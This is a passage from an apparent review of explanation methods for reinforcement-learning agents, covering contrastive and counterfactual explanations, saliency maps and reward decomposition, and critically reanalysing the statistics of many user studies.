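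To answer "why not up?", the program simulates the agent's own path and the path it would take if forced to go up, then averages each predictor over the states on each path. For example, the predictor for the stairs averages 0.56 if the states on the forced path are 3, 2, 1 and 2 steps from the stairs, and 0.13 if those on the agent's own path are 3, 4, 5 and 5 steps away. The explanation would be that going up leads through regions influenced by the stairs and that the other way "feels safer". If the two averages for a source of influence, such as the stairs, are similar, the program leaves that source out of the explanation.

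The predictors are separate from the agent, and their results can differ from its choices. In the first experiment's grid, the action with the most positive and least negative influence matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and over 90% of the time where the influences were strong. The two simulated paths come from the agent's actual policy, so an error in the predictors would affect only the explanation of why one path is better.

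### Which shape is dangerous?

In the first experiment, researchers divided 81 people into four groups. Participants watched an agent in a grid with a green goal and several coloured shapes, and predicted whether it would go up or down. One kind of shape was dangerous, but participants weren't told which. In the first round, the researchers chose the dangerous shape after each person had answered, so that the answer was always wrong. Only the next two rounds counted, and the same shape stayed dangerous in both. After each round, everyone saw what the agent did, and three groups also got an explanation. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

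| Group | Content of the explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | Which path passes near the dangerous shape | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Q-value | The average value of each path, such as 9.85 and 9.69 | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heatmap | The agent's highest value in every square | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| No explanation | None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The experiential group did significantly better than the group with no explanation, but not significantly better than the other two. The significant result is fragile. The paper reports a test statistic of 4.404 with three degrees of freedom, which would not be significant. It is significant with one degree of freedom, which is appropriate for comparing two groups. A test across all four groups, using the counts in the table, gives p = 0.19.

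Participants rated the experiential explanations as easier to understand (4.38 out of 5) than the Q-values (3.28) and the heatmap (3.0). They also found the experiential explanations more complete and satisfying than the heatmap. The experiential explanations had the highest average on every quality except trust.

The explanations differed greatly in the information they gave. To predict the agent's path, participants had to find out which shape was dangerous, and the experiential sentence included this (one example refers to "the dangerous blue obstacles"). The heatmap and the Q-values showed that one path was better, but not what made the other worse. A sentence like "Blue squares are dangerous", which needs no foil or simulation, might have worked just as well as the experiential explanation.

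### A forest full of ducks

The second experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which an agent called Jade gathers materials and makes tools to reach a diamond. It used 15 influence predictors, for sources such as collecting wood, building a table and losing health. The researchers replaced the game's pictures, for instance turning trees into rocks and zombies into ducks, to stop people from relying on what they knew about Minecraft.

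These explanations covered only the next few steps and listed the strongest influences on each course of action. In one example, Jade got wood from the sparse forest, which led her to prioritise building a table, making a stone pickaxe and getting stones. In the dense forest, she would have had to think about a wooden pickaxe, her health and avoiding zombies. The baseline explanation for the same choice was two numbers, 6.99 for the sparse forest and 5.59 for the dense one.

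The 96 participants made one prediction, received their explanation and then predicted a later choice:

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 41% | 72% |
| Agent value | 28% | 28% |
| No explanation | 38% | 34% |

This improvement is large and statistically significant. The experiential group also made smaller errors when ranking the influences on each option by importance. Its mean squared-error score was 1.19, compared with 3.09 for the agent-value group and 3.63 for the group with no explanation.

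Both tasks were close to the text that the experiential group had read. The explanation listed the strongest influences, and the correct prediction was the option linked to the strongest one. When participants explained their choices, they used only the explanation in 43% of their answers. Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue that it didn't give the answers away, because many participants combined it with other ideas, but this shows only that people didn't rely on it completely. The researchers also link the better predictions to the additional information, which the two numbers could not provide.

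The ratings were less clear than in the first experiment. Only "sufficient detail" differed significantly. The paper reports that the experiential explanations did better on it, but the mean it prints for them (3.33) is lower than the mean for the agent values (4.06). One participant who answered every question correctly still complained about not knowing what Jade's goal was.

### Watching what the other action would have done

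*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes COViz, a method that shows the outcomes of two actions in a video rather than in words. It compares the agent's chosen action with a foil, the agent's second-best action. The program forces a simulated car to take the second-best action, lets it follow its normal policy for seven more steps, then returns to the original state and simulates the agent's own choice. In the video, a red rectangle shows where the car would have gone and moves away from the real car as the paths separate.

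Most moments on a highway are uninteresting, so the program ranks them by the difference in value between the states at the ends of the two paths:

importance = |V(end of actual path) − V(end of alternative path)|

Amitai and colleagues also tried choosing moments in which the agent's first choice was much better than its second. Because the second choice was so much worse, the agent corrected the forced action immediately, and the two videos looked almost identical. This is the same problem as with the robot that turns back after one step. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of a single one.

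The researchers trained three cars with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes for each car and judged which of two rewards it prioritised. The first experiment included 115 people in the analysis. Each saw the scenes with COViz, with reward decomposition (which splits the expected future reward by source), with both, or with neither as a control. The second included 49 people, who saw all three explanation formats but not the control.

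| Format | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

Participants scored higher with COViz and reward decomposition combined than with either alone in both experiments (p < 0.001), while the two single formats did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.22 and 0.064). It's unclear how well people would have done by guessing. Guessing between two rewards should give 50%, but Amitai and colleagues describe the scores for the single formats as better than random, which would make sense only if there was another answer option.

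Reward decomposition alone showed bars only for the action the car took, while the combined format also showed bars for the alternative action. Some or all of the gain of 15 to 23 percentage points could therefore have come from comparing the two sets of bars rather than from the video. A group that saw both sets of bars without the video would have shown how much the video added.

Participants' opinions did not match their scores. In the second experiment, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last. Some of those who ranked it last found it confusing. In the first experiment, the control group had the lowest score and the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

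### Why a proposed plan fails

An observer can also propose a complete plan. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) simulate the plan and explain what is wrong with it. If one of its actions is impossible, the explanation identifies a missing precondition. If the plan works but has a higher cost than the agent's, the explanation identifies what raises the cost.

One example comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to get past a skull to reach a key. The agent jumps over the skull. If the observer suggests walking left instead, the explanation is that the agent can't move left when the skull is on its left. If the observer suggests attacking the skull, an action added for the example, the explanation is that attacking has a cost of at least 500 when the skull is there, compared with a total cost of 20 for the agent's plan.

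Users supply the concepts, such as "skull on the left", and classifiers learn to recognise them. To find a missing condition, the program lists the concepts that were absent when the action failed. It then samples similar states in which the action works, and crosses out any concept absent from at least one of them. In one version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, the player can't push until a switch is on. After a failed push, the list might contain "switch on" and "wall on the left". If the program finds a successful push with no wall on the left, it crosses out "wall on the left". If it crosses out every concept, it reports that the vocabulary of concepts is too small to explain the failure.

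Because classifiers make mistakes, the full method gives each concept a probability P of being a necessary condition. With a perfect classifier, P changes as follows each time the action works and the concept is present:

new P = P / (P + p(1 − P))

Here p is the share of all states that contain the concept. If P starts at 0.5, one observation raises it to 0.83 for a concept found in 20% of states, but only to 0.51 for one found in 95%. The second increase is small because a condition that is nearly always present is hard to distinguish from a coincidence.

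### Missing conditions against saliency maps

Sreedharan and colleagues first tested which explanations people prefer. Of 20 participants, 19 chose an explanation that named the missing condition over one that only identified the failed action. Another 20 chose between an explanation of what made actions costly and a list of each action's cost. The number who preferred the explanation is 16 in the main results but 14 in the appendix, and only 16 would be a statistically significant majority.

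Their second test is closer than most to a direct comparison of contrastive and feature-based explanations. Participants played the Sokoban game with the switch. Whenever they tried something impossible, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group read which condition was missing, while the other saw a saliency map and learned that it marked what an AI agent would focus on in that situation. The marked region always included the switch. Both groups had studied the same five concepts beforehand. The researchers excluded 12 of the 60 participants because they didn't confirm that they had looked at the explanation.

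| Explanation | People | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). Times in the saliency group varied widely, with a 95% interval of about 73 to 196 seconds around the average, so a few very slow players may account for much of the difference in time.

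In this test, a sentence stating the rule helped people more than a picture showing where to look. A saliency map can draw attention to the switch, but it can't show that the switch has to be on. The two explanations therefore differed in content and medium, as well as in whether they answered "why did this fail?". A feature-based sentence such as "the switch had the most effect on this action" would have been closer to the sentence it was compared with. The test also measured how well people solved a puzzle, not whether they understood an agent, because the missing condition is a rule of the game and would be the same for any player.

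### Separating the future from the contrast

The successful explanations in these experiments usually described consequences that people could not otherwise have known and also compared two courses of action. The baselines help to separate these effects a little. The Q-values in Alabdulkarim and colleagues' experiments summarised the future and were already contrastive, with one number for the agent's choice and another for the alternative. Yet people who saw such numbers in Crafter predicted no better afterwards than before. The experiential explanations' advantage over this baseline must therefore come from something other than the contrast alone, most likely from naming the objects and events that mattered.

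The kind of consequence an explanation mentions also matters. In the robot-route study by Chen and colleagues, people trusted an explanation more when it said that a move led to the shortest route than when it only stated the move. Saying that the move led to the most flexible future route hardly increased trust.

The COViz experiment has the best comparison for judging what showing a second course of action adds. The control group saw what the car did and scored 31%. The COViz group, which also saw what the car would have done after another action, scored 42%. Amitai and colleagues report a significant improvement over the control group (p = 0.002), apparently for the combined format. But the printed test statistic would give a much smaller p-value for that comparison, so the reported result may be for one of the single formats. It is therefore uncertain whether showing the alternative path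 alone made a significant difference.

A clearer test could easily be made by splitting the Crafter explanations among three groups. One group could read only what Jade would do next, a second only what would have followed from the other choice, and a third both. If the first group predicted as well as the third, the benefit would come from knowing what Jade would do next rather than from the contrast.

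## Saliency maps and reward displays in mental-model tests

The Sokoban experiment tested whether saliency maps helped people solve a puzzle. Three studies from 2020 to 2022 instead tested whether explanations help people form an accurate mental model of an agent. The explanations were saliency maps, displays of the rewards an agent expects, or both. Reward displays had the clearer benefits, partly because participants answered questions about things that the displays showed almost directly.

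### Two ways to make a saliency map

The first way is to alter part of the input, run the agent's network again and measure what changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the game screen, which makes the agent less certain about what is there. The network gives every action a score, and the patch's saliency is half the sum of the squared changes in those scores:

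saliency = ½ ‖scores(original) − scores(blurred)‖²

Repeating this for patches all over the screen gives the map.

Iyer and colleagues (2018) instead hide whole objects and measure the change in the value of the chosen action, Q(s, a). This method has the same weakness as Elizalde's rule, which ranked the delivery robot's parcel above its battery. The first row of the table shows the robot's actual state, in which it has chosen the charger route.

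| State | Value of charger route | Value of direct route | Change for charger route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units, ordinary parcel | 2 | −13 | |
| 5 units, ordinary parcel | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 units, express parcel (20 points) | 12 | −13 | 10 |

By this measure, the parcel is salient and the battery is not.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, correct this by comparing the chosen action with the others. They convert the values into shares that add up to 1:

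P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(a′))

The charger route's share is almost 1 in the actual state. It falls to 0.05 with 5 units of battery and stays near 1 with the express parcel, so the battery is now salient and the parcel is not. The method also gives lower saliency to features that mainly affect how the other actions compare with each other.

Puri and colleagues tested three kinds of saliency map with 40 chess players, who solved puzzles with or without them. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with Puri and colleagues' new maps, 41% with Greydanus and colleagues' maps and 25% with Iyer and colleagues' maps. The paper's text describes Iyer and colleagues' maps as slightly better than no map, which contradicts its table. A map that highlights the pieces behind a strong engine's move hints at the solution, so this test doesn't show that anyone understood the engine. The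 results do show that a poor map can be worse than none, and that findings for one saliency method may not hold for another.

The second way is to trace the output back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the value of the chosen action and divides it among the neurons that produced it, then among the neurons that fed those, until it reaches the pixels. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same at every layer. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant that, in most of the image-processing layers, passes all of a neuron's relevance to its largest contributor, so the resulting map marks fewer areas.

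### Splitting a value by reward

Reward decomposition requires an agent that learns a separate value for each type of reward, c. The total value of an action is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Each part is updated only with its own reward:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next. It is the same for every part, so all the parts describe the same future and can be added up.

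For the delivery robot, the charger route is worth −8 for steps and +10 for delivery, and the direct route is worth −3 for steps and −10 for running out of battery. The charger route is 15 points better in total. It loses 5 points to extra steps, but gains 10 for the delivery and avoids the 10-point penalty. A reward display usually draws these numbers as bars, one for each type of reward.

The method works only if the reward can be split into parts that mean something to people. Programmers have usually done this by hand, but *TalkToAgent* (2025) prompts a language model to do it from the code of the reward function.

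### 124 people and 14 decisions

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) compared saliency maps and reward bars in an experiment they first reported in 2019. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither.

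The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and has to attack an object in one of them. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when its own side is damaged. The reward display had a separate bar for each of six types of reward. To make the saliency maps, a program changed one property of one object at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or raising an object's health by 30%, and recorded how much the expected reward changed.

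Participants went through 14 decisions. At each one they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did and the explanation for their group. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent worked. Researchers scored the descriptions for four ideas worth 25 points each:

- The agent acts consistently.
- It tries to maximise its score.
- It attacks enemies rather than friends.
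- It prefers large, healthy targets.

Further insights earned a few extra points, and mistakes cost a few.

Only the group with both displays scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The difference, calculated from the published test, was about 23 points. This comparison doesn't show whether the combination was better than reward bars alone.

When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the advantage for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). Despite the different p-values, the two effects were fairly close, at roughly 0.46 and 0.31 standard deviations. With about 62 people on each side of a comparison, that difference could easily be due to chance.

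The scoring also favoured participants who saw the reward bars. Writing that the agent maximised its score earned 25 points, and 36 of the 46 people who wrote this had seen the bars. The tutorial had already given them much of that idea by telling them that the bars showed the AI's prediction of its future score.

Some participants found a flaw in the agent, which is a better sign of understanding. Its reward bars predicted heavy losses from hitting its own side, even for attacks on enemies. The agent had learned these values while it was still making random moves for practice, some of which hit its own side, and it kept predicting such accidents after the random moves had stopped. Only eight participants noticed, and all of them had seen reward bars. The bars accurately showed the agent's calculation, but its predictions were wrong. Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent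 behaved differently when it was about to be destroyed. Of the 15 who noticed, 10 had seen the maps.

### Too much to read

Participants who saw the reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). Those who saw both also reported more time pressure than the separate effects of the displays would predict (p = 0.015).

The group that saw both displays had more to read than the other two groups combined. It saw up to four rows of saliency maps, each for a different reward, while the saliency group saw a single row for the total reward. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of combining two formats from the effect of adding more maps. One participant in the group with both displays complained that it was confusing to work out the main factor from "the maps and bars".

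No format was best for helping participants predict the agent's actions. The group that saw both displays was the least accurate at three of the 14 decisions, where the group that saw no explanation was the most accurate. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to overload. But if the four groups were equally good, each would come last about three or four times in 14 by chance, so this is weak evidence that combining the displays reduced accuracy.

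The advantage of reward bars was clearest when an enemy tank was on the map. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, but most people expected it to attack the tank to protect a friendly city. At all three decisions with a tank, the two groups with reward bars predicted best. At one of them, 13 of the 19 people who predicted correctly had seen the bars.

The bars also changed how people made predictions. Many tried to guess which bars they would see next, and the group that saw only bars mentioned the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups did. No group's predictions showed any sign of improving over the 14 decisions.

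### Choosing the moments to show

A saliency map or a set of reward bars explains one moment, so someone has to choose which moments people see. HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Amir and Amir (2018), summarizes a policy by picking the moments when the agent's choice matters most according to its own value estimates. In the version Huber and colleagues used, a moment is important if the best action is worth much more than the second best, and the program leaves out moments that closely resemble ones already chosen.

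Huber and colleagues showed 133 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, short videos of three agents playing Pacman. One agent had the normal rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Half of the participants saw important moments from the agents' play, and half saw moments drawn at random. In each half, some participants also saw a green saliency map over the video.

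In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. In the second, they chose which of two agents should play on their behalf and earned a bonus for choosing the better player.

| Videos | Score for picking objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency | 0.73 | 65% |
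| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with saliency | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people important moments rather than random ones led to significantly better object choices, both with and without saliency maps. It also helped them choose the better agent, but this effect was significant only without the maps. Saliency maps made no significant difference to either score. With random moments, the maps may have made object choices worse. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965, which corresponds to about 0.07 in a two-sided test.

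Among people who saw important moments, those who also saw saliency maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better (p = 0.088), mainly because they noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pacman, which is the kind of information a saliency map shows.

Most participants hardly used the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave in the first task mentioned the green areas, and even fewer did in the second. Huber and colleagues suspect that the maps were hard to follow in a moving video. Some people in pilot studies also misread the maps, taking widely spread attention as a sign of a good agent that considered more information, when the agent had not yet learned what was important.

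### Reward bars in the same design

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, repeated the design with reward bars in place of saliency maps. They analysed responses from 127 people for a highway game and 159 for Pacman. For each agent, participants saw eight highway scenes or five Pacman scenes. Participants then compared pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them.

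Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both games, regardless of how the researchers chose the scenes (p = 0.014 and 0.018 on the highway, p < 0.001 for both comparisons in Pacman). Important moments helped only in Pacman, and only when there were no bars. Adding important moments to the bars did not significantly improve the answers overall.

The combination may have helped with harder cases. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, so its priorities were close. These are the average shares of correct answers about it:

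| Scenes | Without bars | With bars |
|---|---|---|
| Typical moments | 18% | 44% |
| Important moments | 26% | 55% |

The 95% intervals for the two results with bars overlap widely, so this advantage of important moments is only a hint.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have suited the task too well. Participants were asked which reward the agent valued more, and the bars showed how much of each reward it expected. The problem is greater in Pacman, where an agent can care most about the reward with the fewest points because the maze has far more normal pills than power pills or ghosts. The researchers therefore determined each agent's preferences by examining its values and actions over several full games. The bars displayed values from the same agents, so participants with bars saw part of the evidence used to decide the correct answers.

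The groups also differed in medium, since those with bars saw still images and the others saw videos. As in the COViz experiment, better answers didn't make people much more satisfied. In the highway environment, satisfaction and confidence did not differ between the groups.

### What the agent looks at and what it wants

Septon and colleagues argue that reward bars helped people more than saliency maps because people find it hard to infer from a map how the marked features affect a decision. Suppose the delivery robot's battery is the most salient feature when it turns towards the charger. That would be true of a robot that is rewarded for delivering its parcel and needs the charge to do so, but it could also be true of a robot that is rewarded for charging and turns away only when its battery is full. The reward bars would differ, with a large bar for delivery in the first case and for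 charging in the second. An observer with only the map would have to infer the goal from other information, which is why goal identification is a hard test for saliency maps. The SHAP values in Zhang and colleagues' study had the same limitation.

Huber and colleagues tested their saliency maps by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output. The maps depended on the learned weights overall, but not enough on those in the last layers, which turn what the network has detected into a value for each action. As a result, the maps did not distinguish well between actions. Such a map can show reasonably well what the network detects but still be of little help in explaining why the agent chose left rather than right.

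These objections apply to saliency maps as a complete explanation, but they don't show that features are useless to observers. In Nashed and Goldman's driving study, people liked sentences about traffic that named features and gave each one's value, whereas a saliency map would only have marked the other car.

### Do the maps show causes?

Researchers have often used saliency maps to support claims about why an agent acts as it does. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty went beyond saying what the agent focused on and tried to explain its behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with additional experimental evidence.

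Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using agents trained to play two Atari games. They changed the game's state rather than the pixels, so the agent always saw a screen that the game could produce.

The first claim concerned Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel is salient on the map. If this is because the agent aims at tunnels, the tunnel should stay salient when the whole wall moves sideways. But its salience fell when the wall moved left and rose when the wall moved right, so the map depended on where the tunnel was.

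In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. These changes made the agent play worse, to different degrees, but hardly affected the score's saliency. The correlation between the change in the agent's reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27. They also tested the claim that the agent watches for nearby enemies in order to avoid them. Moving enemies closer had almost no effect on how salient they were.

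*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey et al., 2020) concludes that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, and that ideas drawn from them should be tested by experiment. Its results count less against the maps themselves than against inferring from "this area is salient" that "the agent has learned this concept". In Amidar, the map suggested that the agent used the displayed score, and changing the score did affect how well it played. But the map could not show which changes would matter, or why.

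### When the question is about inputs

A saliency map may be enough for someone who only wants to know which inputs an agent uses. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of Atari screens that revealed an expert agent's move, and trained agents that could rely on them. Such an agent can play well for the wrong reason, and its behaviour alone may not show this, but a saliency map can by highlighting the hints. Greydanus and colleagues report that the maps improved non-experts' ability to reason about these agents. For this task, observers don't need to know the agent's goals, only to see that it relies on the wrong input.

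Even so, the maps need interpretation. Greydanus and colleagues found that their best Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, and concluded that it had memorised a sequence of moves that always beat this particular opponent. That is plausible, but Atrey and colleagues wanted researchers to test such explanations, for instance by changing how the opponent moves.

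*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) measures attention to an object by adding up the saliency of its pixels and averaging the total over 50 screens, then compares the results across agents. In Breakout, agents trained with the DQN and QR-DQN algorithms placed about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while those trained with A2C and PPO placed about 20% there. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely at points during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which none of the agents attended to much, had no measurable effect.

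The saliency totals therefore pointed to a real weakness that the agents' ordinary scores did not reveal. The difference between the algorithms also appeared with three other saliency methods. But the algorithms differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that attention to bricks alone made some agents fragile.

A second experiment kept the algorithm the same and changed the rewards. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned nothing. The agents still attended to it, and when they had to choose between the two balls, they sometimes went for the extra one. In another version, the extra ball earned points whenever the paddle hit it. Those agents attended mostly to the extra ball and preferred it in the same test.

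This approach works only for objects that researchers have defined in advance, and it can miss relations such as the distance between two objects. Its users are researchers who can run follow-up experiments, whereas the participants in Huber and colleagues' study had only the videos and had to work out for themselves what the green areas meant.

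## Identifying goals and diagnosing failures

A saliency map can show that an agent relies on the wrong input, as it did for the Atari agents that followed hint pixels. People checking an agent may also want to know what its goal is, why it failed, or whether an update has improved it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people answer each of these questions, and most of the formats that helped showed people something close to the answer.

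### One game, four goals

For their goal-identification study, Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with its own reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill, and 1 for each ghost the agent eats while a pill has turned the ghosts blue.
- **Survive:** half a point for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

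In each question, participants saw a screen from the game and an explanation of one agent's decision there, then picked that agent's goal from the list. The researchers knew the right answer because they had set the rewards. They also paired each of 20 screens with all four agents, so the screen alone gave no clue. Anyone who ignored the explanations would be right 25% of the time on average.

Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. The first was a video of the agent's past behaviour, starting from a similar screen. The second was a chart of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps, with a summary in words. For the delivery robot on the charger route, the chart would show −1 for each of the first seven steps and +9 for the eighth. The third was a sentence naming the agent's next action, and the fourth was a saliency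 map made with Puri and colleagues' method.

The table shows the overall accuracy and the number of correct answers for each goal, out of about 100.

| Explanation | Overall | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past behaviour | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Forecast rewards | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
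| Saliency map | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

Only with the videos did people do clearly better than guessing on every goal. With videos, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with between 5 and 9 with the other formats. About 5 in 100 people would do so by guessing.

### Why some goals were easier to spot

Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the sign of the forecast rewards alone, and about half did. When the rewards were positive, participants rarely chose "lose a life", but only 32% of the answers that named one of the other three goals were correct, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing among the three.

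The forecasts contained enough information for participants to do better. In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), the dot-eating agent earns a point every two or three steps, the pill-and-ghost agent earns one every 20 to 30, and the surviving agent earns half a point at every step. A 40-step forecast would therefore show well over ten rewards for the first agent and one or two for the second. Participants apparently couldn't connect these patterns to the goals. One wrote that they did not understand how the graph related to the game.

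The score of 46 for "survive" with next-action sentences is less impressive than it looks, because participants chose this answer about a third of the time even when it was wrong. They may have preferred to believe that an agent was trying to stay alive.

When participants saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently mistook one goal for another because they and the network considered different features important. The evidence for this is weak, since guessing would produce the same pattern about a third of the time. The results do show that the maps did not measurably help participants.

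The videos confused participants when the agents' strategies overlapped. Participants mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent slightly more often than they identified it correctly. It is also unclear how much the method of choosing the videos helped participants identify goals, because no group watched an arbitrary clip of the same agent. Any footage of an agent chasing blue ghosts might have revealed its goal equally well.

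### Confidence without accuracy

With saliency maps, participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, and 24% of those 188 were correct. With next-action sentences, only 21% of "very confident" answers were correct. Confidence was a useful guide only with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. The exception was five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were correct. Across participants, average confidence and accuracy correlated at only 0.159.

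People's ratings of whole formats did not match their accuracy either. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding at 3.56 with the videos and 3.50 with the next-action sentences, although their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. The forecasts came second in accuracy but last in ratings of confidence, ease and understanding.

Some of the scores may be low because people rushed. Most people answered all 16 questions in three to six minutes, while almost everyone who took more than eight minutes got over 35% right. The survey had comprehension questions but no later attention checks.

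Towers and colleagues did not test causal or contrastive explanations, so their study can't show whether those formats would have done better. The thesis describes a contrastive use of the forecasts, which subtracts the expected rewards of one action from those of another, but Towers did not test these comparisons on people. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the difference between waiting and firing spikes once in each direction and then disappears, so waiting seems only to delay the reward.

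### Stating the reward directly

The simplest way to help people understand an agent's goal may be to give them the reward function. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) distinguishes explanations in terms of features from explanations in terms of policy. For the delivery robot, a feature-based explanation could be "delivery earns 10 points and each step loses 1", and a policy-based explanation could be a demonstration of the routes it takes. The paper proposes an experiment to compare such methods.

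*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports that direct information about the reward worked well whether the reward function was simple or complex. But people found full or nearly full information more demanding, and rewards with more features were harder to understand. Abstractions, which condense the reward into broader terms, were the next most effective approach. In complex settings, they also reduced workload and received better ratings.

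This fits the difficulty people had with reward forecasts in Ms. Pacman, where they had to work backwards from numbers to the rule that produced them. Direct statements are also limited, because they describe the reward that developers gave the agent, and a badly trained agent may behave as if it had a different one. An observer who suspects this fault still needs evidence from the agent's behaviour.

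### Changing the screen to change the action

Counterfactual states can help distinguish an agent's goals from its failures. Suppose Pacman doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have found the path. If it takes the path once the ghost is removed from the screen, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, generate such screens with a technique for translating images, like one that turns horses into zebras and leaves the background alone. They sort recorded screens by the action the agent chose, then train a network G to translate a screen from one action's group to another's. Training pushes the network to meet three requirements:

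1. The new screen looks like a real one. A second network tries to tell them apart.
2. The new screen looks like one in which the agent would choose the target action.
3. Translating the screen to the new action a′ and back to the original action a recovers the original screen s, so that G(G(s, a′), a) ≈ s. This discourages unnecessary changes.

The second requirement relies on a network trained to recognise the groups, not on the agent itself, so the result can be wrong. For the three Pacman agents, the new screens produced the intended action 46–59% of the time, compared with 20–28% for an older method by Olson and colleagues.

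Olson and colleagues had shown that counterfactual screens could help people spot a flawed Space Invaders agent that couldn't see the laser cannon. That test was fairly easy, because the agent probably ignores an object that never changes in the counterfactual screens. In a harder test, Huber and colleagues showed people five screens from each of three Pacman agents with different rewards and asked which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy. One group saw no counterfactual screens, one saw those made by the older method, and one saw those made by the new method.

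| Group | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual screens | 30 | 0.80 |
| Older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

Participants who saw GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals scored significantly better than those who saw none (p = 0.001) or saw the older method's (p = 0.038). Uneven exclusions may have contributed slightly to this result. All three groups began with 30 people, and the researchers removed participants who never looked at the counterfactuals, a rule that could not apply to the group without any. The GANterfactual-RL group lost seven people and may have ended up more attentive on average.

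The better scores did not carry over to a second task, in which participants chose which of two agents should play for them, either to survive longer or to score more points. Neither counterfactual group chose significantly better than the control group. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing the right agent also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score highly by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

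People didn't like the new screens much, and some complained about visual errors. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the screens raised satisfaction compared with the control group, and got a p-value of 0.996. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.008, with lower satisfaction for the new screens, so they probably made people less satisfied even though they improved understanding.

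### Counterfactual states the agent can reach

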